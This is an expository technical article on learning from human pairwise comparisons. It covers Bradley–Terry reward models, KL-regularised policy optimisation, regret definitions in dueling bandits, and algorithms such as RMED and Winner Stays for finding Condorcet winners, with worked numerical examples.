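# Regret versus identification in learning from human comparisons

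## Comparisons, policies and the two learning goals

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Typically, a person is shown two search rankings, or two summaries of the same article, and asked which they prefer. Developers of language models now collect such answers in bulk and train on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described an early version, in which agents acted in an environment without the usual numerical reward. Instead, a human overseer looked at two stretches of behaviour and picked the better one.

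A system that learns from human comparisons can aim at either of two goals. Regret minimisation means making choices that lose as little as possible compared with always choosing the best option. Identification means finding out what people prefer, even between options the system will never choose. The goals overlap, since it is hard to choose well without knowing anything about people's preferences, but a question that helps with one goal can be wasted effort for the other.

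### Why comparisons and not scores

If people score items instead of comparing them, the average score mixes the quality of the item with the scorers' habits, because one reviewer's 4 is another reviewer's 3. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put an absolute value on one.

Recent experiments support Thurstone's view. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. Some judgments were scores against a detailed rubric and others were comparisons. The ranking from comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores, and scoring took more than twice as long. The intended order may not be quite what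 a senior partner means by quality. Single comparisons were also far from reliable. They favoured the document intended to be better at a rate of 0.669, against 0.542 for rubric scores and 0.5 for chance. Most of the advantage of comparisons appears only when many noisy judgments are combined.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a similar test in which the same experts rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between experts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons took much more work (45,900 of them against 3,750 ratings), but their advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The comparisons put the paintings in order but gave no scale, so the researchers needed the ratings to tell whether the top one deserved a 5 or a 3.

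Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this loss matters a good deal when an improvement on one prompt has to be traded against an improvement on another.

### A table of three options

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, say three styles of summary. Put each pair to people many times and record how often the option in the row beats the option in the column:

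| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

This table is the preference matrix. Entries on opposite sides of the diagonal add up to one, so three numbers determine the whole matrix. The learner does not observe these probabilities directly. It repeatedly picks a pair of options and gets one noisy answer each time. Researchers call this problem the dueling bandit, each comparison a duel and each option an arm.

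A pair's gap is how far its probability is from one half. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, write it as Δ(i, j) = q(i, j) − 1/2, where q(i, j) is the probability that i beats j. The gap between A and B is 0.10, and between A and C it is 0.25. The number of comparisons needed to tell which option is ahead grows with one over the square of the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 150 comparisons are enough to put A and B in the right order with 95 per cent confidence, and 24 are enough for A and C. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that no finite number is enough when the gap is exactly zero.

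A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. Here it is A. A Condorcet winner may not exist, since preferences can be cyclic, but much of the theory assumes one does.

### From answers to a learned reward

A language model can produce far more responses than any table could hold, so developers need a rule that carries over from the pairs people have judged to the pairs they have not. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a number, its reward r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

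P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The table above fits the model exactly, with rewards of 1.10 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes how developers usually fit a reward to human comparisons. They sample two responses to each prompt from a language model and ask labellers which is better. They then train a network to score responses so that the recorded answers are as probable as possible. The network is often the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its scores are the learned reward. Each answer adds −log P(winner beats loser) to the loss that training minimises. If the network already scores the winner well above the loser, this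 term is close to zero and the network changes little, but if it scores the loser higher, the correction is large. If A beat B in 60 out of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their scores would be log(60/40), or about 0.41.

The predicted answers depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The model also predicts answers for pairs that nobody has compared. If A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's and 1.10 higher than C's, then B's must be 0.69 higher than C's, which gives the 0.67 in the table. This reduces the number of comparisons needed if people's answers have the Bradley–Terry form. Otherwise the 0.67 is a guess, because in a general preference matrix the entries for A–B and A–C don't constrain the entry for B–C.

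### Policies and what optimisation does to them

A policy is a rule of behaviour. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. The base policy is the model before anyone optimises it against a learned reward, and the deployed policy is whichever policy is put into use afterwards.

The standard way from one to the other is KL-regularised optimisation. In the notation of Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, with π for the base policy, developers look for the policy μ that maximises

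(average of r(x) over responses x drawn from μ) − (1/β) × KL(μ ‖ π)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under μ of log(μ(x)/π(x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as μ moves probability onto responses that the base policy rarely gives. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: it holds the model near the kind of output on which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety. The number β sets the pressure, with a large β meaning a weak penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues attach their β to the penalty instead, so theirs is the inverse of this one.)

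The problem has an exact solution:

π_r(x) = π(x) × exp(β r(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π_r into the objective. It becomes (log Z)/β − (1/β) × KL(μ ‖ π_r), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the best μ is π_r itself. Real training only approximates this, and Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption, but it is a good guide to the direction in which optimisation pushes.

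Now let the base policy nearly always produce C, and apply the rewards from the three-option table:

| Pressure β | A | B | C | Chance that two sampled responses are one A and one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 23% |

The exponential does the work. At β = 10 it multiplies the weight of A by about 59,000 and that of C by 1.

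### Off-policy preferences

An off-policy preference is a preference between options that a given policy never or almost never produces. Whether a preference is off-policy therefore depends on the policy. In the example, the preference for A over B is off-policy for the base policy, which would produce that pair about twice in 100,000 draws. It is on-policy for the policy optimised at β = 10, which produces the pair in nearly a quarter of draws. People's tastes are the same in both rows. But if labellers compared only samples from the base policy, they would almost never see the pair, and the network would have to extrapolate the scores of A and B from other responses.

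Practitioners also apply the words more loosely to data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that "on-policy" comparisons in this sense are between outputs of the current family of models, and reports a widespread belief that they train better. The evidence is mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Zephyr for two rounds, using an automatic judge instead of people. In the first round, a ready-made set of comparisons raised Zephyr's win rate on a benchmark by 12.7 points, while comparisons between its own responses raised it by 5.6. After a first round on the ready-made set, ready-made comparisons added 3.0 points in the second round and comparisons between Zephyr's own responses added 12.5. Llama-3 did better on its own responses throughout, and the smaller Phi-2 did worse on them. So which comparisons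 are useful seems to depend on the current policy.

Razeghi (2026) notes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that ready-made labelled pairs also cannot show how often a model asks a clarifying question instead of answering, because they include no responses the model wrote itself.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of learning from comparisons often conflate the loss while learning, the loss of the final choice, and knowledge of the objective. The two losses are called cumulative regret and simple regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) distinguishes cumulative regret, which counts the whole interaction, from simple regret, which depends only on the final recommendation.

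The three-option table is enough to show that all three quantities differ. Under a common definition that Busa-Fekete and colleagues give, the regret of a comparison is the average of the gaps by which the best option beats the two options shown. The regret is then 0.05 for comparing A with B, 0.125 for A with C, and 0.175 for B with C. Comparing A with itself adds no regret but provides no information.

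Suppose a learner compares A with B 200 times and A with C 200 times, then settles on A. Its loss while learning is 35 and its final choice is very probably optimal, but it has no direct evidence on whether people prefer B to C. Comparing B with C 200 times would teach it more about the objective, but would double its loss to 70 without changing its final choice. A hasty learner might instead compare A with B five times, take the majority and stop. It loses only 0.25 while learning, but about 32 per cent of the time it ends up with B and then loses 0.10 on every later use.

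In much of the bandit literature, "identification" means naming the best option. The 400-comparison learner has done this, but knowing the objective requires more.

Which loss deserves attention depends largely on who sees the comparisons. Saad and colleagues give search engines and recommender systems as natural settings for relative feedback, because users there already compare alternatives. But those users want a good result, and they bear the loss during learning when they are shown two inferior options, B and C, so that the system can learn.

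In paid annotation, by contrast, nobody relies on the responses being compared, so a pair of dreadful answers costs the buyer as much as a pair of excellent ones. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers labelled comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer pays according to the number of comparisons, and the benefit is the quality of the final model. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that simple regret suits the training of language models better than cumulative regret. It also favours looking for the best policy directly over using comparisons to estimate the reward model for its own sake.

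Some products fall in between. ChatGPT has shown users two draft answers and asked which they prefer, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and trains on the user's choice. In these products, each comparison is part of the service as well as a training example, so the quality of the options again affects the user.

Learning the B–C entry reduces neither kind of loss while A remains available. If A is withdrawn, the learner that asked 70 questions can switch to B at once, but the learner that asked 35 has to ask more or assume the Bradley–Terry model filled in the entry correctly.

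## Regret and the comparisons it leaves unmade

The regret figures given so far for options A, B and C average the gaps between the two compared options and the best option. This is one of several definitions in use, and they assign different amounts of regret to the same comparison. Those amounts largely determine which entries of the preference matrix an algorithm ever learns.

### Strong, weak and gap-weighted regret

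Write Δᵢ for the gap by which the Condorcet winner beats option i, so that Δ is zero for the winner itself. Four charges for comparing i with j are common:

- Strong regret, gap-weighted: (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/2
- Weak regret, gap-weighted: the smaller of Δᵢ and Δⱼ
- Strong regret, binary: 0 if i and j are both the winner, otherwise 1
- Weak regret, binary: 0 if at least one of i and j is the winner, otherwise 1

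For the three styles of summary, where A beats B by a gap of 0.10 and C by a gap of 0.25, the charges are:

| Comparison | Strong, gap-weighted | Weak, gap-weighted | Strong, binary | Weak, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A with C | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B with C | 0.175 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Strong regret is positive for every comparison except the winner with itself, while weak regret is positive only when the comparison leaves out the winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reserve the word "strong" for the larger of the two gaps instead of their average, which changes the amount of regret but not which comparisons have none.

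Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, describe where strong and weak regret each fit. A search engine can test two ranking methods by interleaving their results on one page and noting which method supplied the first result the user picks. The user gets the best page when both halves come from the better method, so strong regret is the natural measure. A food-delivery app that recommends two restaurants succeeds if one of them is the user's favourite, so weak regret makes more sense.

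The choice between gap-weighted and binary regret matters most when options are close. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the options. If each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, the total is proportional to 1/Δ, whereas under binary regret it remains proportional to 1/Δ². Wang and Ding use this conversion to compare results stated in the two forms. The rest of this section uses gap-weighted strong regret unless otherwise stated.

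### Why strong regret grows with log T

Under strong regret, the only comparison that adds no regret also gives no information, so a learner incurs regret whenever it learns something. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out how much information a learner must gather over T rounds.

The result covers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. Some such condition is necessary because a learner that compared option 1 with itself in every round would have no regret if option 1 were the winner, but would perform very badly otherwise.

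The unit of evidence is the divergence between a biased coin and a fair one:

d(p, ½) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))

with natural logarithms. This is the KL divergence of the previous section applied to a single yes-or-no answer. If option i beats option j with probability p, it gives the average weight of one answer against the idea that the two are level. It is zero at p = 0.5 and close to 2Δ² when the gap Δ is small.

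The argument compares the real world with an imagined one that is identical except that a losing option i narrowly beats every option that really beats it. In the imagined world i is the Condorcet winner, so a good learner would spend nearly all its rounds comparing i with itself, which it should hardly ever do in the real world. The two worlds differ only in the probabilities that i beats those options, so the learner can tell the worlds apart only by comparing i with them.

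Now suppose the learner gives up on i when the evidence against it adds up to 0.9 log T. The answers it has seen are then about T^0.9 times more probable in the real world than in the imagined one. So in the imagined world it would see answers like these, and wrongly drop the winner, with a probability of roughly 1/T^0.9. Dropping the winner costs an amount proportional to T. The expected loss in the imagined world is therefore around T^0.1, which is a power of T, and the condition on the learner rules that out. The same reasoning works for any fraction below 1, so for large T the evidence has to reach log T:

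Σ d(q(i, j), ½) × N(i, j) ≥ log T

Here N(i, j) is the expected number of times the learner compares i with j, q(i, j) is the probability that i beats j, and the sum runs over the options j that beat i. Loosely, an error adds about T to the regret, so its probability must fall to about 1/T.

The learner can choose which rivals supply the evidence. Comparing i with j costs (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/2 and yields d(q(i, j), ½), so each rival has a price per unit of evidence, and the cheapest plan is to buy everything from the rival with the lowest price. Adding up over the losing options gives the lower bound:

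R(T) ≥ log T × Σᵢ minⱼ (Δᵢ + Δⱼ) / (2 d(q(i, j), ½))

where R(T) is the expected regret after T rounds, i runs over the losers and j over the options that beat i. The inequality holds in the limit of large T.

If the winner is the rival that rules out option i with the least regret, then Δⱼ is zero and the regret term for i is about 1/(4Δᵢ). Halving the gap Δᵢ quadruples the number of comparisons needed but halves the regret from each one, so the total regret from these comparisons doubles.

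The bound requires very little knowledge of the matrix. For each loser, the learner needs strong evidence of one defeat, or weaker evidence of several that adds up. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 losers, so a learner that uses one rival per loser can leave the other 4,851 pairs almost uncompared. Komiyama and colleagues point out that a more naive approach, which makes every pair's confidence interval narrow enough, takes about log T comparisons per pair, so its regret grows with the square of the number of options. They also show that the bound is the same if the learner knows that the options have a strict order from best to worst. The learner must still rule out each loser.

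### How RMED reaches the bound

The algorithm that Komiyama and colleagues propose is called Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, or RMED. It keeps a running total of the evidence against each option:

Iᵢ = Σ N(i, j) × d(observed share of wins of i over j, ½)

This time N(i, j) is the actual number of comparisons so far, and the sum covers the options that i has beaten in at most half of their comparisons. The quantity exp(−Iᵢ) serves as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. If i has beaten every rival in more than half of their comparisons, Iᵢ is zero and the likelihood is 1.

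The option with the smallest total is the current favourite. Any other option remains a candidate as long as its total exceeds the favourite's by no more than log t, where t is the current round number, plus a small allowance that depends on the number of options. RMED goes through the candidates in turn and usually compares each with the favourite. When the favourite's turn comes and no option leads it, RMED compares the favourite with itself, which adds no regret if the favourite is the winner.

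Because log t keeps rising, an option that has dropped out eventually becomes a candidate again. RMED then compares it a few more times until its total exceeds the threshold again, and it drops out for longer. The number of comparisons per loser therefore follows log t almost exactly.

The simplest version, RMED1, attains the lower bound whenever comparing each loser with the winner rules that loser out with the least total regret. A second version, RMED2, estimates the best opponent for ruling out each loser as it runs. This requires rough estimates of the whole matrix, so RMED2 compares every pair at least α log log t times, where α is a constant the user sets. This minimum grows very slowly. With α = 3, the value used in the experiments, it is about 8 comparisons per pair after a million rounds. Komiyama and colleagues proved that a variant that knows T in advance matches the bound, including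 the constant, and they believe RMED2 does too.

These algorithms were tested on five sets of preferences. In one set, the options were 16 popular kinds of sushi, the probabilities came from the tastes of 5,000 Japanese people, and the Condorcet winner was mildly fatty tuna. RMED1 had less than half the regret of the best earlier algorithm on every set except an artificial cycle.

RMED's guarantee is sharpest for very long runs. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) proves a bound for finite runs, proportional to the sum of log T/Δᵢ over the losers. Its method runs two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits, in which each choice brings a numerical loss. One copy picks the first option and the other picks the second, and a copy incurs a loss when its option loses the comparison. The pair's regret is the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy keeps one running score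 per option, so the method can keep strong regret low without a preference matrix or any estimate of how often one particular loser beats another.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the log T/Δᵢ rate to systems that show more than two options at a time, and derives its lower bound from that of Komiyama and colleagues. The log T/Δᵢ rate is the best possible on only some preference matrices, because it assumes the learner eliminates each loser by comparing it with the winner.

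### Three options and a million rounds

Komiyama and colleagues give a small example in which option 1 beats both 2 and 3 with probability 0.7, and option 2 beats option 3 with an unknown probability q. Options 2 and 3 each have a gap of 0.2 to option 1.

Suppose the learner rules out option 2 by comparing it with option 1. The evidence per comparison is

d(0.3, ½) = 0.3 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 1.4 = −0.1532 + 0.2355 = 0.0823

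For a million rounds, log T is 13.82, and dividing by 0.0823 gives 168 comparisons to rule out option 2. Each adds (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 to the regret, or 16.8 altogether. The calculation is the same for option 3, so the total regret is 33.6. In the remaining 999,664 rounds, the learner compares option 1 with itself. These figures come from the leading term of the bound, and a real run also incurs some regret from early mistakes.

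Going from one million rounds to ten million adds log 10 to the evidence required. Over the additional nine million rounds, each loser needs 28 more comparisons and regret grows by 5.6.

This calculation doesn't involve q. As long as q is not far from one half, the minimum regret is 33.6 whether people slightly prefer 2 to 3, slightly prefer 3 to 2 or have no preference. RMED1 compares 2 with 3 once at the start. After that it does so only in rounds where its records wrongly show option 1 tied with or behind another option, and the expected number of such rounds has an upper limit that doesn't grow with T. RMED2 compares them about eight times in a million rounds. If q is 0.6, eight comparisons put option 2 ahead 59 per cent of the time, put option 3 ahead 17 per cent of the time and otherwise end in a tie. The learner therefore has overwhelming evidence that option 1 is the best but only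 weak evidence about which option is second.

With q at 0.6, the learner would need 686 comparisons to determine whether option 2 or option 3 is second best, because each comparison yields evidence of only 0.0201 toward the same standard of log T. Each comparison adds 0.2 to the regret, because neither option is the winner. The extra regret is 137, about four times the regret from finding the winner and ruling out both rivals.

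### When the cheapest rival is another loser

An algorithm built to minimise regret can still compare losing options with each other, because the minimum in the lower bound ranges over every option that beats i, and the one that incurs the least regret is not always the winner.

In the example, comparing 3 with 2 costs twice as much as comparing 3 with 1. It is worth doing if each answer carries more than twice the evidence. Comparing 3 with 1 always takes 168 comparisons and costs 16.8 over a million rounds. For comparing 3 with 2, the figures depend on q:

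| Probability q that 2 beats 3 | Comparisons of 3 with 2 needed to rule out 3 | Regret from them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 686 | 137 |
| 0.70 | 168 | 33.6 |
| 0.78 | 83 | 16.6 |
| 0.90 | 38 | 7.5 |

When q is above about 0.78 (Komiyama and colleagues put the threshold at 0.79), the best plan for ruling out option 3 is to compare it with another loser. At q = 0.9, this lowers the minimum total regret from 33.6 to 24.3.

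How often this happens depends on the matrix, and it was rare in the data that Komiyama and colleagues examined. In their matrix for six ranking functions from a scientific search engine, the fourth function loses to the winner with probability 0.54 and to the second function with probability 0.55, so a comparison with the second function gives stronger evidence against it. But the regret per unit of evidence is about 6.2 for comparisons with the winner and about 9.0 for comparisons with the second function. Among 16 ranking functions from a Microsoft dataset, the winner was occasionally not the rival with the lowest regret per unit of evidence, but using it anyway raised the regret of the comparisons by less than 1.2 per cent on average. To get a large difference, Komiyama and colleagues constructed four options with a cycle among the losers.

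A learner that minimises regret therefore does sometimes learn about pairs of losers, but it favours lopsided pairs, where a few answers are enough to eliminate an option. When people are nearly indifferent between two losers, comparing them yields little evidence for the regret it incurs, so the learner has no reason to do it. The learner compares even a lopsided pair only as many times as it needs to eliminate an option. For example, the 38 comparisons at q = 0.9 leave no real doubt that 2 beats 3, but they determine q only to within about 0.1.

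### Why weak regret can stay finite

Under weak regret, comparing the winner with a challenger adds no regret. The learner can therefore keep its favourite in one slot and use the other to test alternatives. If the favourite is the true winner, this testing can continue indefinitely without adding regret.

Chen and Frazier turned this idea into an algorithm called Winner Stays. It scores each option by its wins minus its losses and compares the two options with the highest scores, breaking ties in favour of those it has just compared. In practice, the current winner faces one challenger after another. Each match continues until one side reaches a higher score than any option has had so far. The winner then stays on, and the loser sits out until all the other options have had their turn and a new pass begins.

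After each complete pass, the incumbent's lead over every other option has grown by N, the number of options. To unseat it, a challenger has to overcome that lead, while the incumbent needs to extend it by only one win. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with favourable odds plays until they have either won a set amount or lost everything. The chance of ruin shrinks geometrically as the initial stake grows. With three options and a true winner that beats the others with probability 0.7, the chance that the true winner loses its next match is at most 3.4 per cent after one pass, 0.27 per cent after two and 0.02 per cent after three.

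The expected weak regret is then a sum of rapidly shrinking terms, and the sum is finite. If p is the smallest probability with which any better option beats a worse one, Chen and Frazier's bound on binary weak regret is

N/(2p − 1)² + pN²/(2p − 1)³

For three options and p = 0.7, this comes to about 117, whether the algorithm runs for a thousand rounds or a billion. In a simulation with 50 options, where every better option beat every worse one with probability 0.8, the algorithm found the best option after about 500 comparisons, and its regret stopped growing after that.

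Strong regret can't level off in this way. To check its current favourite, the learner has to compare different options, and every such comparison adds to strong regret. If the learner stops checking, its chance of having the wrong favourite stays fixed, while the regret from a wrong favourite keeps growing with T.

Chen and Frazier's version of Winner Stays for strong regret balances the regret from making passes against the regret from keeping a wrong incumbent. After pass ℓ, it compares the incumbent with itself about β^ℓ times, where β is slightly above 1. The chance that the incumbent is wrong falls as ((1 − p)/p)^ℓ, so if β is below p/(1 − p), each of these stretches adds at most one unit of expected regret. Because the stretches grow exponentially, the number of passes within T rounds grows with log T. Each pass also adds regret, so total regret grows with log T, in line with the lower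 bound.

An algorithm designed to minimize one kind of regret can do poorly at minimizing the other. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues (2024), in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, simulated 150 options and found that the strong regret of two weak-regret algorithms, including Winner Stays, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Neither algorithm ever compares an option with itself, so both incur strong regret in every round.

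Saad and colleagues also asked how small weak regret can be. When the winner has the same gap Δ against every rival and no gap between losers is larger, no algorithm can in general achieve gap-weighted weak regret below a constant times K/Δ, where K is the number of options. They give an algorithm that attains this bound.

When the winner beats everyone narrowly and some losers beat others by a wide margin, their second algorithm does better by comparing losers with each other. It holds one option fixed and looks for the rival that beats it most often. Once the fixed option has lost by enough, the algorithm moves on to the next. No rival beats the true winner on average, so with high probability the algorithm eventually stays on it for good and incurs no further weak regret. If there are 100 options, the winner beats each of the others by a gap of 0.01, and every loser has some rival that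 beats it by a gap of 0.4, the first algorithm's regret bound is about 10,000 and the second's is about 625, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Comparing losers with each other can also be a waste. Wang and Ding's algorithm for weak regret finds its first incumbent through knockout tournaments, in which some losers must meet. Each match runs until one side is clearly ahead, so a match between two nearly tied losers can last almost indefinitely, even though its result doesn't affect which option is best. Wang and Ding held the winner's smallest gap at 0.30 and narrowed the gap between losers. Each halving of that gap multiplied the number of comparisons needed to find the winner by about 4.6. Once the gap was 0.05 or less, the opening tournaments no longer finished within a million rounds.

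The remedy is to cap the number of comparisons in a match. If the learner knows that the winner beats every rival by a gap of at least 0.2, then 55 comparisons are enough to get any match involving the winner right with 95 per cent probability. A match that is still undecided after 55 comparisons is very probably between two losers, so either can advance without harm. However, the learner has to know a minimum gap in advance, and Wang and Ding leave open how it could learn one along the way.

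Binary weak regret is the number of rounds that don't include the winner. If its expected total is finite, so is the expected number of times the learner compares option 2 with option 3. The learner can keep comparing 1 with 2 and 1 with 3 forever, and so estimate both probabilities to any precision, while its estimate of q stops improving.

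## Identifying the best option and identifying the whole objective

In paid annotation every comparison costs the same, so the natural measure of effort is the number of comparisons made before stopping. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this number the sample complexity, and use the term pure exploration for learning that aims to keep it low. Such a learner usually doesn't learn people's full preferences, because its standard task is to identify the best option, which requires only a small part of the preference matrix.

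The most common form of the task is fixed-confidence identification. The user sets an error probability δ, say 0.05. The learner picks pairs one at a time, decides when to stop and gives its answer. The answer must be right with probability at least 1 − δ on every preference matrix that the assumptions allow, and the learner aims to use as few comparisons as possible. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, give the example of a company that tests versions of its website and then shows the best one to a much larger audience. The company accepts some lost sales during the test, provided the test is short. In the fixed-budget variant, the number of comparisons is fixed in advance and the learner minimises the chance of a wrong answer.

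### What there is to identify

The answer can be the best option, a full ranking, every entry of the preference matrix to within some margin, or a reward function. For the three styles of summary, A, B and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough price for the first three. The figures assume a learner that already knows the size of the gaps, but not their direction, and accepts a total error probability of 5 per cent:

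| Target | What the learner must establish | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best option | A beats B, and A beats C | about 215 |
| Full ranking | A beats B, and B beats C | about 250 |
| Every entry to within 0.05 | Three probabilities | about 2,900 |

Finding the ranking takes few comparisons here because there are only three options and the closest pair is at the top. Estimating the matrix entries takes more than ten times as many, since the learner has to find out how often B beats C, not just which of them wins more often. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward function and the matrix contain the same information.

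Most of the literature on pure exploration covers only the first two rows. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that the learner's target is the best option or a ranking, not the matrix. Finding the set of the k best options falls between finding the best option and finding a ranking. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding that set when each option has a hidden utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model. As δ approaches zero, the algorithm's expected number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum. Goldberger and Rudi know of no earlier algorithm that does this, even for k = 1.

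### Two ways to prove that an option is the winner

The obvious way to confirm a Condorcet winner is to compare it with every rival until each result is clear. This costs about

log(1/δ) × Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the gap by which the winner beats option i. In their 2026 paper on Condorcet winners, Saad and colleagues take this as the best earlier guarantee that holds with high probability. A single near-tie can dominate the sum: a rival that loses to the winner by a gap of 0.01 adds 10,000 log(1/δ) on its own.

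If a Condorcet winner exists, though, the learner can also find it by elimination, since any option that loses to something is not the winner. The four-option cycle that Komiyama and colleagues constructed shows how much this can save. Each entry is the gap by which the option in the row beats the one in the column, and a minus sign means that it loses:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
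|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **2** | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| **3** | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| **4** | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Suppose option 1 beats each of three other options with probability 0.6, and the others beat one another in a circle (2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, 4 beats 2) with probability 0.9. Confirming the winner by comparing option 1 with each of the others takes on the order of (3/0.1²) log(1/δ), or 300 log(1/δ), comparisons. Ruling out each loser by showing that it loses to its strongest rival takes on the order of (3/0.4²) log(1/δ), or about 19 log(1/δ). A learner that already knew which options to compare and how large the gaps were would need 205 comparisons per loser against option 1, or 615 in total, but only 13 per loser against the strongest rival, or 39 in total.

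None of the 39 comparisons includes option 1, so the learner can identify it as the winner with 95 per cent confidence without any data on how strongly people prefer it to the other options. The conclusion also depends entirely on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. If people slightly preferred option 2 to option 1, every option would lose to some other option and there would be no Condorcet winner, but the same 39 comparisons would still lead the learner to choose option 1. Direct comparisons with option 1 would reveal the mistake.

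### The cost of finding a strong rival

A real learner doesn't know in advance which rival beats which loser by a wide margin. Saad and colleagues work out what it costs to find one. Take a losing option i and list its defeats from heaviest to lightest. Choose a position s on the list, and let g be the gap of the defeat in that position, so that s rivals beat i by at least g. With K options in all, a learner that picks rivals at random has to try about K/s of them before it meets one of these, and each trial takes around 1/g² comparisons. The two parts of the cost are then

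search: Σᵢ K/(s g²) + log(1/δ) × maxᵢ K/(s g²)

certification: log(1/δ) × Σᵢ 1/g²

where s and g can differ from one loser to the next. The maximum in the search cost allows for bad luck. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ has to cover an unusually long search, but it is very unlikely that many searches are unusually long at once, so the extra allowance is about the size of one.

Saad and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs no more comparisons than direct confirmation or search plus certification with the best s for each loser, whichever needs fewer. A lower s means a stronger rival, which takes fewer comparisons to certify but more to find.

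In the cycle, K is 4, s is 1 and g is 0.4, so the search costs 75 + 25 log(1/δ). At δ = 0.05 the formulas give about 206 for search and certification together and about 899 for direct confirmation. With more options, the search matters more. Suppose there are 100 options, the winner beats all the others by 0.1, and each loser has either one or ten rivals that beat it by 0.4:

| Error probability δ | Direct confirmation | One strong rival per loser | Ten strong rivals per loser |
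|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29,700 | 65,600 | 8,200 |
| 0.000001 | 136,800 | 79,100 | 15,600 |

These figures leave out the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors, so only their proportions mean much. When each loser has one strong rival among 99 candidates, searching for that rival isn't worthwhile until δ falls below about 0.0008. Most of the comparisons in the search are needed at any confidence level, while the number needed for direct confirmation grows with log(1/δ).

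### How the elimination algorithm scores options

The algorithm that achieves this bound starts with a guess at the total number of comparisons it will need. In each round it divides an equal share of these comparisons among the remaining options, scores each one, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. Starting from 64 options, it takes 20 rounds to get down to one.

Each candidate's share pays for three things:

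- A quarter goes on looking for a strong rival among all K options, including those already dropped. The search tries many rivals briefly and spends more comparisons on the ones that seem to beat the candidate most heavily.
- Another quarter measures the gap against the rival found, using new comparisons. If the candidate loses, the (negative) gap counts towards its score. If it wins, this part of the score is zero.
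- The remaining half estimates how the candidate does in its harder matches against the other remaining candidates. The estimate is a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its gaps.

The last part is there because the winner may nearly tie with some option. The search would then find that option, and the winner would score about zero, no better than a mediocre loser whose strong rivals the search had missed. But the winner may beat the other options comfortably, and the estimate in the last part reflects this. Many losers get a negative value there. At least half the gaps among any group of candidates are zero or negative, so at least a quarter of the candidates must tie or lose at least a quarter of their matches.

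At the end of a run, the algorithm can justify stopping in two ways. It can test directly whether the last remaining option beats all the others, or it can check whether the best-scoring option it dropped in each round had a clearly negative score. If neither test succeeds, it doubles its guess and starts again.

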